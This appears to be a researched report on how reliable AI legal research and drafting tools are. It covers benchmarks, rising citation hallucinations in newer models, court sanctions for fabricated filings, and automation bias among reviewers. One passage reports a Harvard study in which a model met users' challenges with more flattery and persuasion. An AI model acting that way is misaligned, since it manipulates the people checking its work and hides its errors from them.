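By the following year, AI products scored higher than lawyers in a test of legal research. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* study, published in October 2025, large US law firms helped write 200 research questions with model answers. Three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT answered them in July 2025. Lawyers from a US firm also answered them and could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of each score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

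The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the products scored 78% to 81% and the lawyers 71%, according to the news site LawNext. With only 200 questions, the differences among the products are too small to rank them, but their lead over the lawyers is more convincing. The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on three-quarters of the questions, by a mean of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by only 9 points. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question, while the products answered in seconds or minutes.

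In its February 2025 study, Vals AI gave four legal AI products and a group of independent lawyers the same tasks, with mixed results on document work. Harvey's product scored 94.8% on questions about documents, and the lawyers scored 70.1%. CoCounsel scored 77.2% on summaries, and the lawyers scored 50.3%. The lawyers did better at redlining (marking changes to a draft contract), scoring 79.7% against 65.0% for the best product.

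These results show that AI does not always do worse than a lawyer working alone. But the research study left out much of what lawyers do. Each question stood alone, with no chance to ask the client for a missing fact. Each question also named the jurisdiction to search, which removed a common source of error for the AI products. The lawyers may have lost some marks because of style, since their answers were shorter and did not always include every point in the model answer. They also received fewer scores of zero than the AI products did.

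The study also did not cover the most widely used research products. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, as the rules allowed. A vendor that expects a bad result has a reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate the quality of the market's products as a whole. At least one participant is also a customer of Vals AI, although Vals AI kept the questions secret from all participants.

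The study's biggest limitation for a firm worried about declining quality is its date. It measured these products during three weeks in July 2025, and a product that beat lawyers then may now have a different model, harness or index.

### Whole documents instead of single answers

The main public test of legal work in 2026, Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), covers longer tasks. It gives a model an instruction and a client's files, and the model has to produce a finished document. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), a model has to review the contracts of a company that is up for sale and report which ones restrict a change of ownership. Each task has a list of criteria, such as facts and conclusions the document must contain, and the model passes the task only if the document meets all of them.

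Few documents pass, though the results have improved quickly. In May 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 7.1% of tasks. In July, Artificial Analysis ran its own version on 120 private tasks. Claude Fable 5 passed 14.2% of them, and 13 of the 28 models passed none. In the latest results, from November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1% (Vals AI, *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, 2026). The three tests used different harnesses and graders, and Harvey removed 17 criteria that no answer could have met before the last one, so part of the rise may come from changes to the test.

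The same models meet nearly all the individual criteria. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of them. If a task has 35 criteria and a model has a 96.3% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 35 in only about 27% of tasks. If its chance on each criterion falls to 94.6%, it will meet all 35 in only about 14% of tasks. That is close to the actual result for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which met 94.6% of the criteria and passed 16.3% of tasks.

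In that example, the share of flawless documents nearly halves, but the average number of faults per document rises only from 1.3 to 1.9. A partner who reads a few documents a week would probably not notice.

Most of the remaining faults are probably omissions or conclusions that the criteria do not accept, which are harder to see than invented facts. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1*, a later version of its test, gives no credit to a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, about three such hallucinations per 100 tasks, so the best models seldom make up important facts when they have the client's files.

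LAB has limits too. AI models do the grading, and none of the three reports gives a score for human lawyers, who might also miss one criterion in 35. Vals AI turned off internet access, so its test cannot show whether a model would have found a recent court decision. The test also covers only models, not the legal products that vendors build on them.

### Newer models are not always more accurate

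Many users assume that an upgrade won't make an AI tool worse. Liu and colleagues tested this for legal citations by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They modelled the requests on real court documents that had contained fabricated citations. They checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced against the legal databases CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as a hallucination if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference.

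The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. By mid-2024, the rate had fallen to 1.23% with GPT-4o. It then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025, more than five times the GPT-4o rate. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

If hallucinated citations are spread randomly across documents, a brief with 20 citations will contain at least one hallucinated citation about 22% of the time at the GPT-4o rate and about 74% of the time at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice they probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. But newer models put more citations in each document, which raises the risk. They also tend to cite less famous cases, so a lawyer is less able to recognise a wrong one from memory.

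Each of the eight models was at some point the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so people who stayed with that version moved from one model to the next without choosing to. A small firm that checked its results in 2024 might reasonably have relaxed its review, then faced five times the error rate a year later under the same product name. GPT-5.1 was better than GPT-4o at many other things, so general reports of improvement would have wrongly reassured the firm.

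The study covers one company, one kind of request and models up to late 2025, so its results do not mean that newer models are usually worse at legal work. It also leaves out misgrounded citations, where the trend may have been different. On LAB, upgrades can bring large gains. In Vals AI's November results, GPT-6 Astra passed 7.1% of tasks and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 16.3%. The final version of Mistral's Large 4 passed two fewer tasks out of 120 than the preview version, a difference that chance could easily explain. Someone who accepts every upgrade without checking it will probably gain on average but will not know which tasks have got worse.

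Those tasks may all belong to one field of law. Grupen and colleagues sorted LAB's practice areas into three groups and found that a different model did best in each. Claude Opus 4.7 led on corporate transactions and funds, GPT-5.5 on regulated industries and young companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on privacy, tax and private clients. Pass rates were so low that each lead probably comes from a handful of tasks. If the pattern is real, a vendor that replaced Sonnet with Opus would make its tool better for a firm's deal lawyers and worse for its tax lawyers.

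### Guessing and abstaining

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it can say that it has no answer (*abstain*) or guess. A lawyer who reads "I could not find a case on this point" loses some time doing the research another way, but a confident guess may go straight into a filing. Models guess partly because many tests penalize a wrong answer no more than a blank one, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable model that abstains.

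Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures this tendency with factual questions on six subjects, including law. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong, partial and missing answers. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Argon and a medium-effort setting of Gemini 4 Carbon. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it failed to answer correctly.

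The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a tool fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two tools each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a hallucination rate of 60%, it gives wrong answers to 12 of the remaining 20 questions. If the second has a rate of 4%, it gives about one wrong answer, and its user can see that it struggled with the other 19. Both tools would get the same score on a test that measures only accuracy.

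The difference matters even more when quality drops. Suppose a fault in the retrieval index leaves each tool unable to answer 10 more questions properly. The first tool now gives about 18 wrong answers instead of 12, all in the same confident style. The second still gives about one wrong answer, but it now fails to answer 29 questions properly instead of 19. Its users would soon complain that it had stopped finding things, and somebody would look for the cause.

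AA-Omniscience tests what models remember, while legal products usually give them documents to work from. A legal product built on a model that tends to guess may therefore be reliable when retrieval works but guess when it fails. Similarly, when ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law in Vals AI's research study, it said so but often answered from memory anyway. The graders sometimes gave these answers partial marks.

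Demir tested guessing on a task closer to legal research. Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion with its description of what an earlier case decided removed, and the model has to pick the right description from a list. Every list also includes the option "none of these", which is the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions because Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case. On those questions, the six text-writing models still picked a description 38% to 86% of the time. Most were small, cheap models, and nearly all ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models might do better. But vendors may well use small models for routine steps that the lawyer never sees.

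AI tools can also abstain too often. Jev, the most cautious system in Demir's test, gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. It picked a wrong description 30% of the time when none was right, but it abstained on 26% of the questions that did have a right answer. Lawyers who get that many needless refusals may switch to a tool that always answers.

Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably expose its errors. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law in early 2026 and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave 19 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 9, Perplexity gave nine and ChatGPT four. The instructions required a definite verdict in the voice of a Supreme Court judge, which probably encouraged overconfidence.

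ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2, correctly answered all 20 problems in two areas of settled law, but only seven of 10 problems that mostly involved a 2018 change to the law. Ten problems are too few for a precise rate. The researchers suggest that decades of older judgments in the training data outweigh a recent amendment, and the gap is consistent with that explanation. A lawyer who had come to trust the tool on settled questions would have had little warning that it was less reliable on the new law.

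## What an unnoticed drop would do to clients, firms and courts

Court decisions are the largest public record of AI errors that the people who signed the work missed. They give a good idea of the harm a single error can do, but are much less useful for judging whether any tool has got worse.

### What courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with invented citations and other false material from AI. It listed 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and about 712 by late December (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By November 23, 2026, it listed 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

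Lawyers account for a minority of the US cases. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the entries on October 12 and found 2,184. Of the 1,492 from the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving US lawyers was 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date. Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and the median payment in lawyers' cases that involved one was $3,000.

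Court documents are harder to get outside the United States, so coverage there is thinner. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The number of new decisions seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. But some of the decline probably comes from delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, yet the database held only about 712 at the end of 2025. Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions since then, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably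 rise too.

### Filings that reached a judge in 2026

In January 2026 a partner at a Delaware law firm filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. Five days later the other side told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The partner admitted using an AI tool to revise the text, blamed a paralegal's check, and filed a corrected version the next day. According to the judge's order (Will (2026), *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. For example, it still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp., a real 2002 decision, for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake aligned with it, but that decision is about using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the idea.

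According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the partner chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running a trial of the tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. In November the court ordered the partner to pay $2,500 and spared the firm because of those precautions. His clients had already won the fee dispute, so the errors did not make them lose the case.

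A client suffered more harm in a New Mexico murder appeal, *State v. Sandoval*. The defence lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare the main brief and signed it without checking the facts or the law. He told the justices he had expected a "bulletproof summary of proceedings". According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), which summarises the court's order, the brief included testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, one of them a police officer named Michelle Amarillo. It also attributed false testimony to real people, including claims about threats and about what the gunman wore, and misdescribed two of the court's own decisions.

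In September the court held the lawyer in contempt and ordered him to pay $5,000. It found that he showed "a lack of concern for his client" (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The court also threw out all the written arguments in the appeal and appointed a public defender, so the client has to start again. The lawyer had not told the client about the false statements or the contempt proceedings.

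Having more lawyers sign a filing does not necessarily mean that more of them check it. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers had broken the same rule by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented authority. The court released one of them from further sanctions and penalised the other four according to their roles.

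Larger sums can be at stake. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) describes a £16 million High Court dispute in London between two Nigerian oil companies, in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented.

Nothing in the accounts of these cases suggests that a tool had recently got worse. AI tools make errors like these even when their quality is steady, and here review failed to stop them.

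### Why the court record is a poor gauge of declining quality

The database mostly contains the easiest kind of error to prove. A copy of Charlotin's list from January 2026 details the 50 latest decisions, 47 of which involve at least one fabricated case. Seventeen involve misdescribed law or documents, and 16 of those also involve a fabricated case. The two kinds of error may usually occur together or, more worryingly, people may rarely notice a misdescribed case until a fabricated one makes them read the whole filing closely. If the latter is true, the database is misleading in the same way as a firm's count of fabricated citations, which can fall while the tool gets worse.

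The problem already seems to be moving that way. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US federal appeals court, which observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Two litigators, Jodi Swick and Jarrett Ganer, give examples from their own cases in Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026). One opponent sued their client for breaking a contract and quoted terms that appeared nowhere in it. Another cited only real cases but relied on a lawyer's sworn statement that did not exist. Swick and Ganer inferred from the documents that AI had written them, but this is difficult to prove.

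An error also enters the record only if somebody looks for it and a judge then writes about it. Opponents do much of the checking, as in *Leiske*, and sometimes the court does it, as in a Delaware federal case covered in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. But a federal judge in Texas, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, Bloomberg Government reports. In a January 2026 case against the city of Topeka, Kansas, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through his own checking software, which found at least two fabrications and several misdescribed sources.

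Some errors in court filings help the other side, which then has no reason to report them. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by Harvey in which even the best models, when writing briefs, sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments that had appeared in earlier filings.

The count also rises when more people use AI or when courts pay more attention, even if the tools stay the same. The number of entries involving US lawyers grew almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. The share of Texas lawyers using AI about doubled between 2024 and 2026, so a larger number of users can't explain most of that growth. Heavier use, more checking by opponents and more judges writing about the problem probably all contributed. Charlotin started collecting cases only in April 2025, so his coverage of earlier years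 may be less complete.

Even a real decline in one model would be hard to find in these figures, because courts take months to respond. In *Lexos*, the filings date from July 2025 and the decision from February 2026. The busiest quarter came just after the release of GPT-5.1, which Liu and colleagues found hallucinated legal citations five times as often as GPT-4o, but many of that quarter's decisions must concern work done before that release. Vaquill also found that 466 of the 587 entries for US lawyers do not identify the tool.

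Finally, the lawyers in the record are not typical of those who buy specialised legal AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, examined 114 US cases up to October 2025 (Pfefferkorn, *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*). Solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the 129 practices involved, and only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. Large firms may check their filings better, but much of their work never goes to court, so a fault in a product they use for contracts would almost never show up in the database.

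### Work that has no opponent

When a lawyer drafts a contract, the other side's lawyer usually reads it, but to protect their own client. A buyer's lawyer will object to a clause that hurts the buyer and may keep quiet about one that hurts the seller. If a clause is merely unclear, both sides may sign it without noticing, and the fault stays hidden unless they later have a dispute.

An advice letter gets even less scrutiny. Suppose a tool applies the wrong deadline and the lawyer tells a client that it is too late to sue. The client gives up the claim and the real deadline passes. Nothing later reveals the mistake, so the client never learns that they lost money.

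In due diligence, lawyers examine a company's contracts before their client buys the company. If they miss a clause that lets a major customer leave after a change of ownership, the buyer could find out within weeks of the sale, but only if the customer does leave. If the customer stays, the buyer will never know that it paid too much for an insecure contract.

Delay can also prevent a client from recovering losses. In New York, for example, a client generally has three years from the date of a lawyer's mistake to sue for malpractice, even if the client discovers it later, although the period can be extended while the lawyer continues to act on the same matter. A client who discovers a bad clause five years after it was drafted may therefore be too late to sue.

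### How many errors would escape

The effect of a drop depends on how many errors the tool makes and what share of them reviewers find, known as the *catch rate*. Suppose a large firm uses AI to help produce 2,000 documents a month, and 4% of the drafts, or 80, contain a serious error. If reviewers catch 75% of these, 60 get corrected and 20 reach clients, courts or the other side.

If the error rate doubles to 8%, 160 drafts are faulty and 40 escape review. The catch rate may also fall, for example because reviewers have learned to trust the tool. If it falls to 60%, 64 escape. The table extends these figures to 47 days, the length of the Claude Code episode of March and April 2026. Counting a month as 30 days, the firm produces about 3,100 documents in that time.

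| Situation | Faulty drafts a month | Corrected a month | Escaped a month | Escaped in 47 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the drop | 80 | 60 | 20 | 31 |
| Error rate doubles | 160 | 120 | 40 | 63 |
| Catch rate also falls to 60% | 160 | 96 | 64 | 100 |
| Catch rate falls to 37.5% | 160 | 60 | 100 | 157 |

In the third situation, 69 more faulty documents leave the firm over 47 days than otherwise would. No individual lawyer is likely to notice. If 100 lawyers each handle 20 of the documents a month, the average lawyer goes from missing one error every five months to missing about two every three months, and by definition does not know about any of them.

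The number of corrections is a better warning sign, but it can also fail. If the error rate doubles and reviewers stay equally careful, they make 120 corrections a month instead of 60, which a firm would notice if it kept count. In the last row, however, reviewers still make 60 corrections a month while five times as many errors escape, so a firm that counted corrections would conclude that nothing had changed.

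Few of these errors would become public. If one document in ten is a court filing, about 10 of the 100 faulty documents in the third situation would go to an opponent with a reason to check them. The other 90 would be contracts, letters and reports. Many of those would never cause a loss, but if one in 20 did, a fault that lasted less than seven weeks would cause losses for four or five clients.

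### The same mistake on both sides

Legal work has some protection against one lawyer's mistakes, because another lawyer often reads the result. That protection is strongest when the two make different mistakes. If each side's lawyers independently miss a certain kind of problem in one contract out of 20, both sides miss it in only one out of 400. If both sides rely on the same model, and a change to that model leads them to miss the problem in the same contracts, both could miss it in as many as one out of 20.

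Many firms rely on the same few products and models. A change to one model could therefore lead a seller's lawyer to leave out a clause and the buyer's lawyer to miss the omission. In court, the same wrong reading of a statute could appear in both sides' arguments and in a judge's assistant's AI-assisted draft. The judge might then take the agreement as a sign that the reading was right.

However, firms that use the same model will not always experience the same faults. Vendors add their own instructions and retrieval, and many large firms use several products. For example, Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 mostly did not affect firms that used Claude through Amazon or Google. Opposing lawyers also ask different questions, since one wants support for an argument and the other wants to find its weaknesses. A fault that affects many firms at once may also be discovered sooner, if they report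 it and somebody compares the reports.

Nobody has documented a case in which a model change misled both sides and the judge, but false material from AI has already ended up in rulings. In June 2025 a Georgia appeals court vacated an order in which a trial judge had sided with a party who appeared to have relied on cases invented by AI. Belanger (2025), in *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes the order as apparently the first known ruling of its kind. The other side and the judge each had a chance to look up the cases, but neither stopped the error before the judge signed the order.

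Judges have also made such mistakes. Bloomberg Government reports that Chuck Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, criticised two federal judges in 2025 for publishing faulty rulings. Judges appear in only a handful of the US entries that Vaquill counted, but that is weak evidence of how often they use AI. A losing party can appeal, but appeals are expensive, and a ruling that misdescribes a real case can look like an ordinary disagreement about the law.

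An error in a ruling can also spread further than one in a brief, because later courts may follow it and AI research tools may retrieve it as a real source. Even a judge who exposes an invented case usually has to name it, which puts the name into legal databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases label these references so that researchers don't mistake them for real law.

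### Who bears the loss

The client usually suffers first, through a lost claim, a bad contract or a delayed appeal. To recover the loss from the lawyer, a client generally has to prove that the lawyer was careless and that careful work would have led to a better result. A lawyer who cited an invented case without looking it up has little defence. But if a lawyer checked the work as carefully as the profession expects and still missed a subtle error, a court may find no negligence, and the client will bear the loss. A drop in quality that produced mainly subtle errors would therefore leave clients with more of the losses.

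Courts have mostly refused to let lawyers blame their tools. In *Leiske*, Will wrote that lawyers cannot delegate their duty to make a reasonable inquiry, whether to a paralegal or to an AI program. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer had used CoCounsel. According to Vaquill, the appeals court said that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies. But in *Gharavi v. Google*, which is in Charlotin's database, a citation to a nonexistent case came from Bloomberg Law. The court accepted that relying on Bloomberg Law was an honest mistake and imposed no sanction.

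Fake citations also waste the time of opposing lawyers and courts. Opposing lawyers search for cases that don't exist, and courts increasingly make the lawyer at fault pay for that time. In Illinois, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that found their fake citations. It is harder to compensate courts for their own time. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York, complained of having to study the law on AI misconduct instead of settling a routine question of procedure.

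Insurance may cover a client's claim for negligence, but lawyers' policies commonly exclude fines and sanctions. They also usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. A claim made in 2031 over a faulty contract from 2026 could therefore fall under the firm's 2031 policy, which might have a new exclusion for AI. Many policies also treat claims from related errors as one claim with one payment limit, so an insurer and a firm could easily disagree about whether 60 faulty contracts caused by the same model change count as one claim or 60.

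The vendor is likely to pay the least. Software contracts typically make the customer responsible for checking the output, and often limit the vendor's liability to about a year's fees. If a firm pays $200,000 a year for a tool and an overlooked clause costs its client $5 million, a vendor with such a limit would owe at most about 4% of the loss. The company that made the underlying model usually has no contract with the law firm.

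To recover even that much because of a silent update, a firm would have to show that the tool had changed before it produced the document, and that the old version would have produced the right answer. No published case has yet traced a legal loss to a silent change in a model. That is weak evidence that such losses haven't happened, because the information needed to prove one rarely reaches a court. Will's unusually thorough order in *Leiske* required the partner to explain how and when he had used the AI tool, who had typed the requests and how the output got into the brief, but not which version of the model was used.

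## Why careful reviewers miss errors in AI work

The harm from a drop in an AI tool's quality depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. The main randomised trials of AI-assisted legal work did not measure that share, only how fast people worked and how good the finished work was. Medical researchers have tested reviewers more directly, by giving doctors wrong AI advice and counting how often they followed it. Much of what follows about lawyers is therefore inferred from studies of doctors.

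### What the trials with law students measured

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first randomised trial, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The researchers timed the students and graded their work without knowing who had used AI. The sample was small, with 60 students doing four tasks each, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently. An error left in the work may lower a student's grade, but the grade doesn't show how many other errors the student found and removed. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested AI summaries and highlighting with 206 law students and also concentrated on efficiency.

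A later trial by Schwarcz and other colleagues came closer to measuring review. Law students did six tasks with Vincent AI (a legal tool that uses retrieval), with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Some students therefore handed in false material they could have removed.

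Even this trial doesn't show what share of the AI's errors the students caught, because it measured only the errors left in the finished memos. If two false statements from o1-preview reached the memos, the students caught 80% of its false statements if it made ten, but none if it made only two. The good result for Vincent AI could likewise be due to an accurate tool or to careful students. Planting a known number of errors in the drafts would make it possible to calculate the share caught, and medical researchers have done something similar.

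### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. Sánchez (2026) reviews research on doctors and AI in *Augmentation or erosion?* and considers an experiment with 27 radiologists the clearest test of this bias. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

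Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but they still got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Sánchez points out that real systems make far fewer mistakes than this one, and that the radiologists knew no patient would suffer.

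Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for their reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped. The partner who filed the false citations in *Leiske v. Kidd* also had more exposure to the subject than most, since he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee.

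Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, which exaggerates the harm because right advice improves a doctor's answers. Only part of each gap comes from doctors being misled, and the rest is the missing benefit of right advice. A smaller study avoids this problem by having the same ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many AI mistakes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

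That last study is probably the most relevant to law, because it concerns omissions. A lawyer who gets a list of five contracts that restrict a change of ownership will naturally check those five. A sixth contract that the tool missed may get less attention than it would have without the list.

However, doctors don't always follow AI advice. Sánchez also describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors would have done much better if they had accepted everything it wrote, so some must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

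The problem also occurs with human advice. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI system. A partner who signs a trusted associate's memo without checking it takes a similar risk. However, an AI tool's error rate can change overnight, which seldom happens with an associate's judgment.

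Lawyers can look up a citation and find out at once whether the case exists, while the radiologists in these studies have no such reference for a mammogram. Automation bias should therefore do less damage where a quick search gives a definite answer, if the lawyer runs it. But to catch an omitted clause or a misread fact, the lawyer has to repeat much of the original work, and is in nearly the same position as the radiologist.

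### When the source seems to agree

Many legal tools attach sources to their answers so that lawyers can check them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in medicine. Forty-six doctors in dermatology received 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its sources. After judging whether each source supported the AI's answer, they could change their own. The system raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one of the 46 did worse with it.

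In 48 cases, the AI was wrong and the doctor had started with the right answer. In 25 of those cases, the doctor judged that none of the sources supported the AI's answer, and gave up the right answer only twice. In the other 23, the doctor thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, and gave up the right answer 15 times.

The doctors had some reason to trust a supportive source. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in at least one source, the AI's answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they saw none. But the sources may not have changed anyone's mind. A doctor who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, then switched because of the answer itself. The researchers can't separate the two explanations because they did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random.

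Similarly, opening the source behind a misgrounded citation in a legal memo protects the lawyer only if they read closely enough to notice that it doesn't support the claim. Lawyers may be more vulnerable than these doctors in one respect, because each doctor had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, while a lawyer reviewing an AI memo often has no answer of their own to compare it with. On the other hand, lawyers spend much of their training learning to argue about what a text supports, though no comparable experiment shows how much that helps.

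### Editing a draft, sometimes in a hurry

Psychologists call the influence of a first figure or draft on later judgments *anchoring*. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, a column on Thomson Reuters' website, argues that an AI draft is an especially strong anchor because it looks like something a lawyer would write. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?*, attributes lawyers' overreliance on AI to its persuasive, human-like text. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* adds that the proofreading skills lawyers develop over their careers are poorly suited to catching AI's errors. These are arguments, and there is little experimental evidence from law.

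The best of it comes from a randomised trial at the University of Minnesota with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, gives the details:

1. The students had up to 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule from five sources. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
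2. They answered six multiple-choice questions without AI or the sources.
3. They had up to 60 minutes to write a memo applying the rule to new facts, again without AI.
4. They all had 20 minutes to revise that memo with Gemini.

The last step often improved weaker memos but made many of the stronger ones slightly worse, although the researchers had expected it to improve them all. The students had just written these memos themselves and had a financial incentive to do well, yet some accepted changes that harmed their work. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz suggests that the students were tired and short of time and deferred too much to the AI. He says that AI can make a writer's meaning less precise by subtly changing the wording, and that writers may miss the change because they already know what they meant.

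Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation, and chance could account for part of the pattern. Students who get very high marks have usually had some luck, perhaps with the grader, and tend to score lower next time whatever tool they use. No group in the trial revised its memos without AI, so researchers can't separate this effect from harm done by Gemini.

Doctors in at least one real clinical setting evidently did not copy an AI's assessments wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped prepare patients' consultations with specialists. When the researchers tried to tell from the doctors' notes which consultations had involved PreA, they did little better than chance. But the doctors were writing their own notes, while an associate who edits an AI draft starts with the AI's words already on the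 page.

Challenging a tool's answer may not help reviewers catch errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group challenged answers they believed were wrong. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other kinds of persuasion. A lawyer who questions a wrong answer could therefore become more confident in it.

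*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined how time pressure affected medical experts estimating the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments made with AI, they switched from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side 38 times, or about 7%. The rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further off when they had to hurry. The researchers had too little data for more than a simple comparison. If the pattern holds in law, a lawyer facing a deadline might accept wrong advice no more often than usual but make more serious mistakes when they do.

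Deadlines also limit how much a lawyer checks. The Minnesota researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when tired or under an artificially tight deadline, which is hard advice to follow in a busy practice. Even people with enough time may skip checks if nobody seems to care about the result. Axios reports that service workers studied in a March 2026 paper failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

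### Whether skills fade

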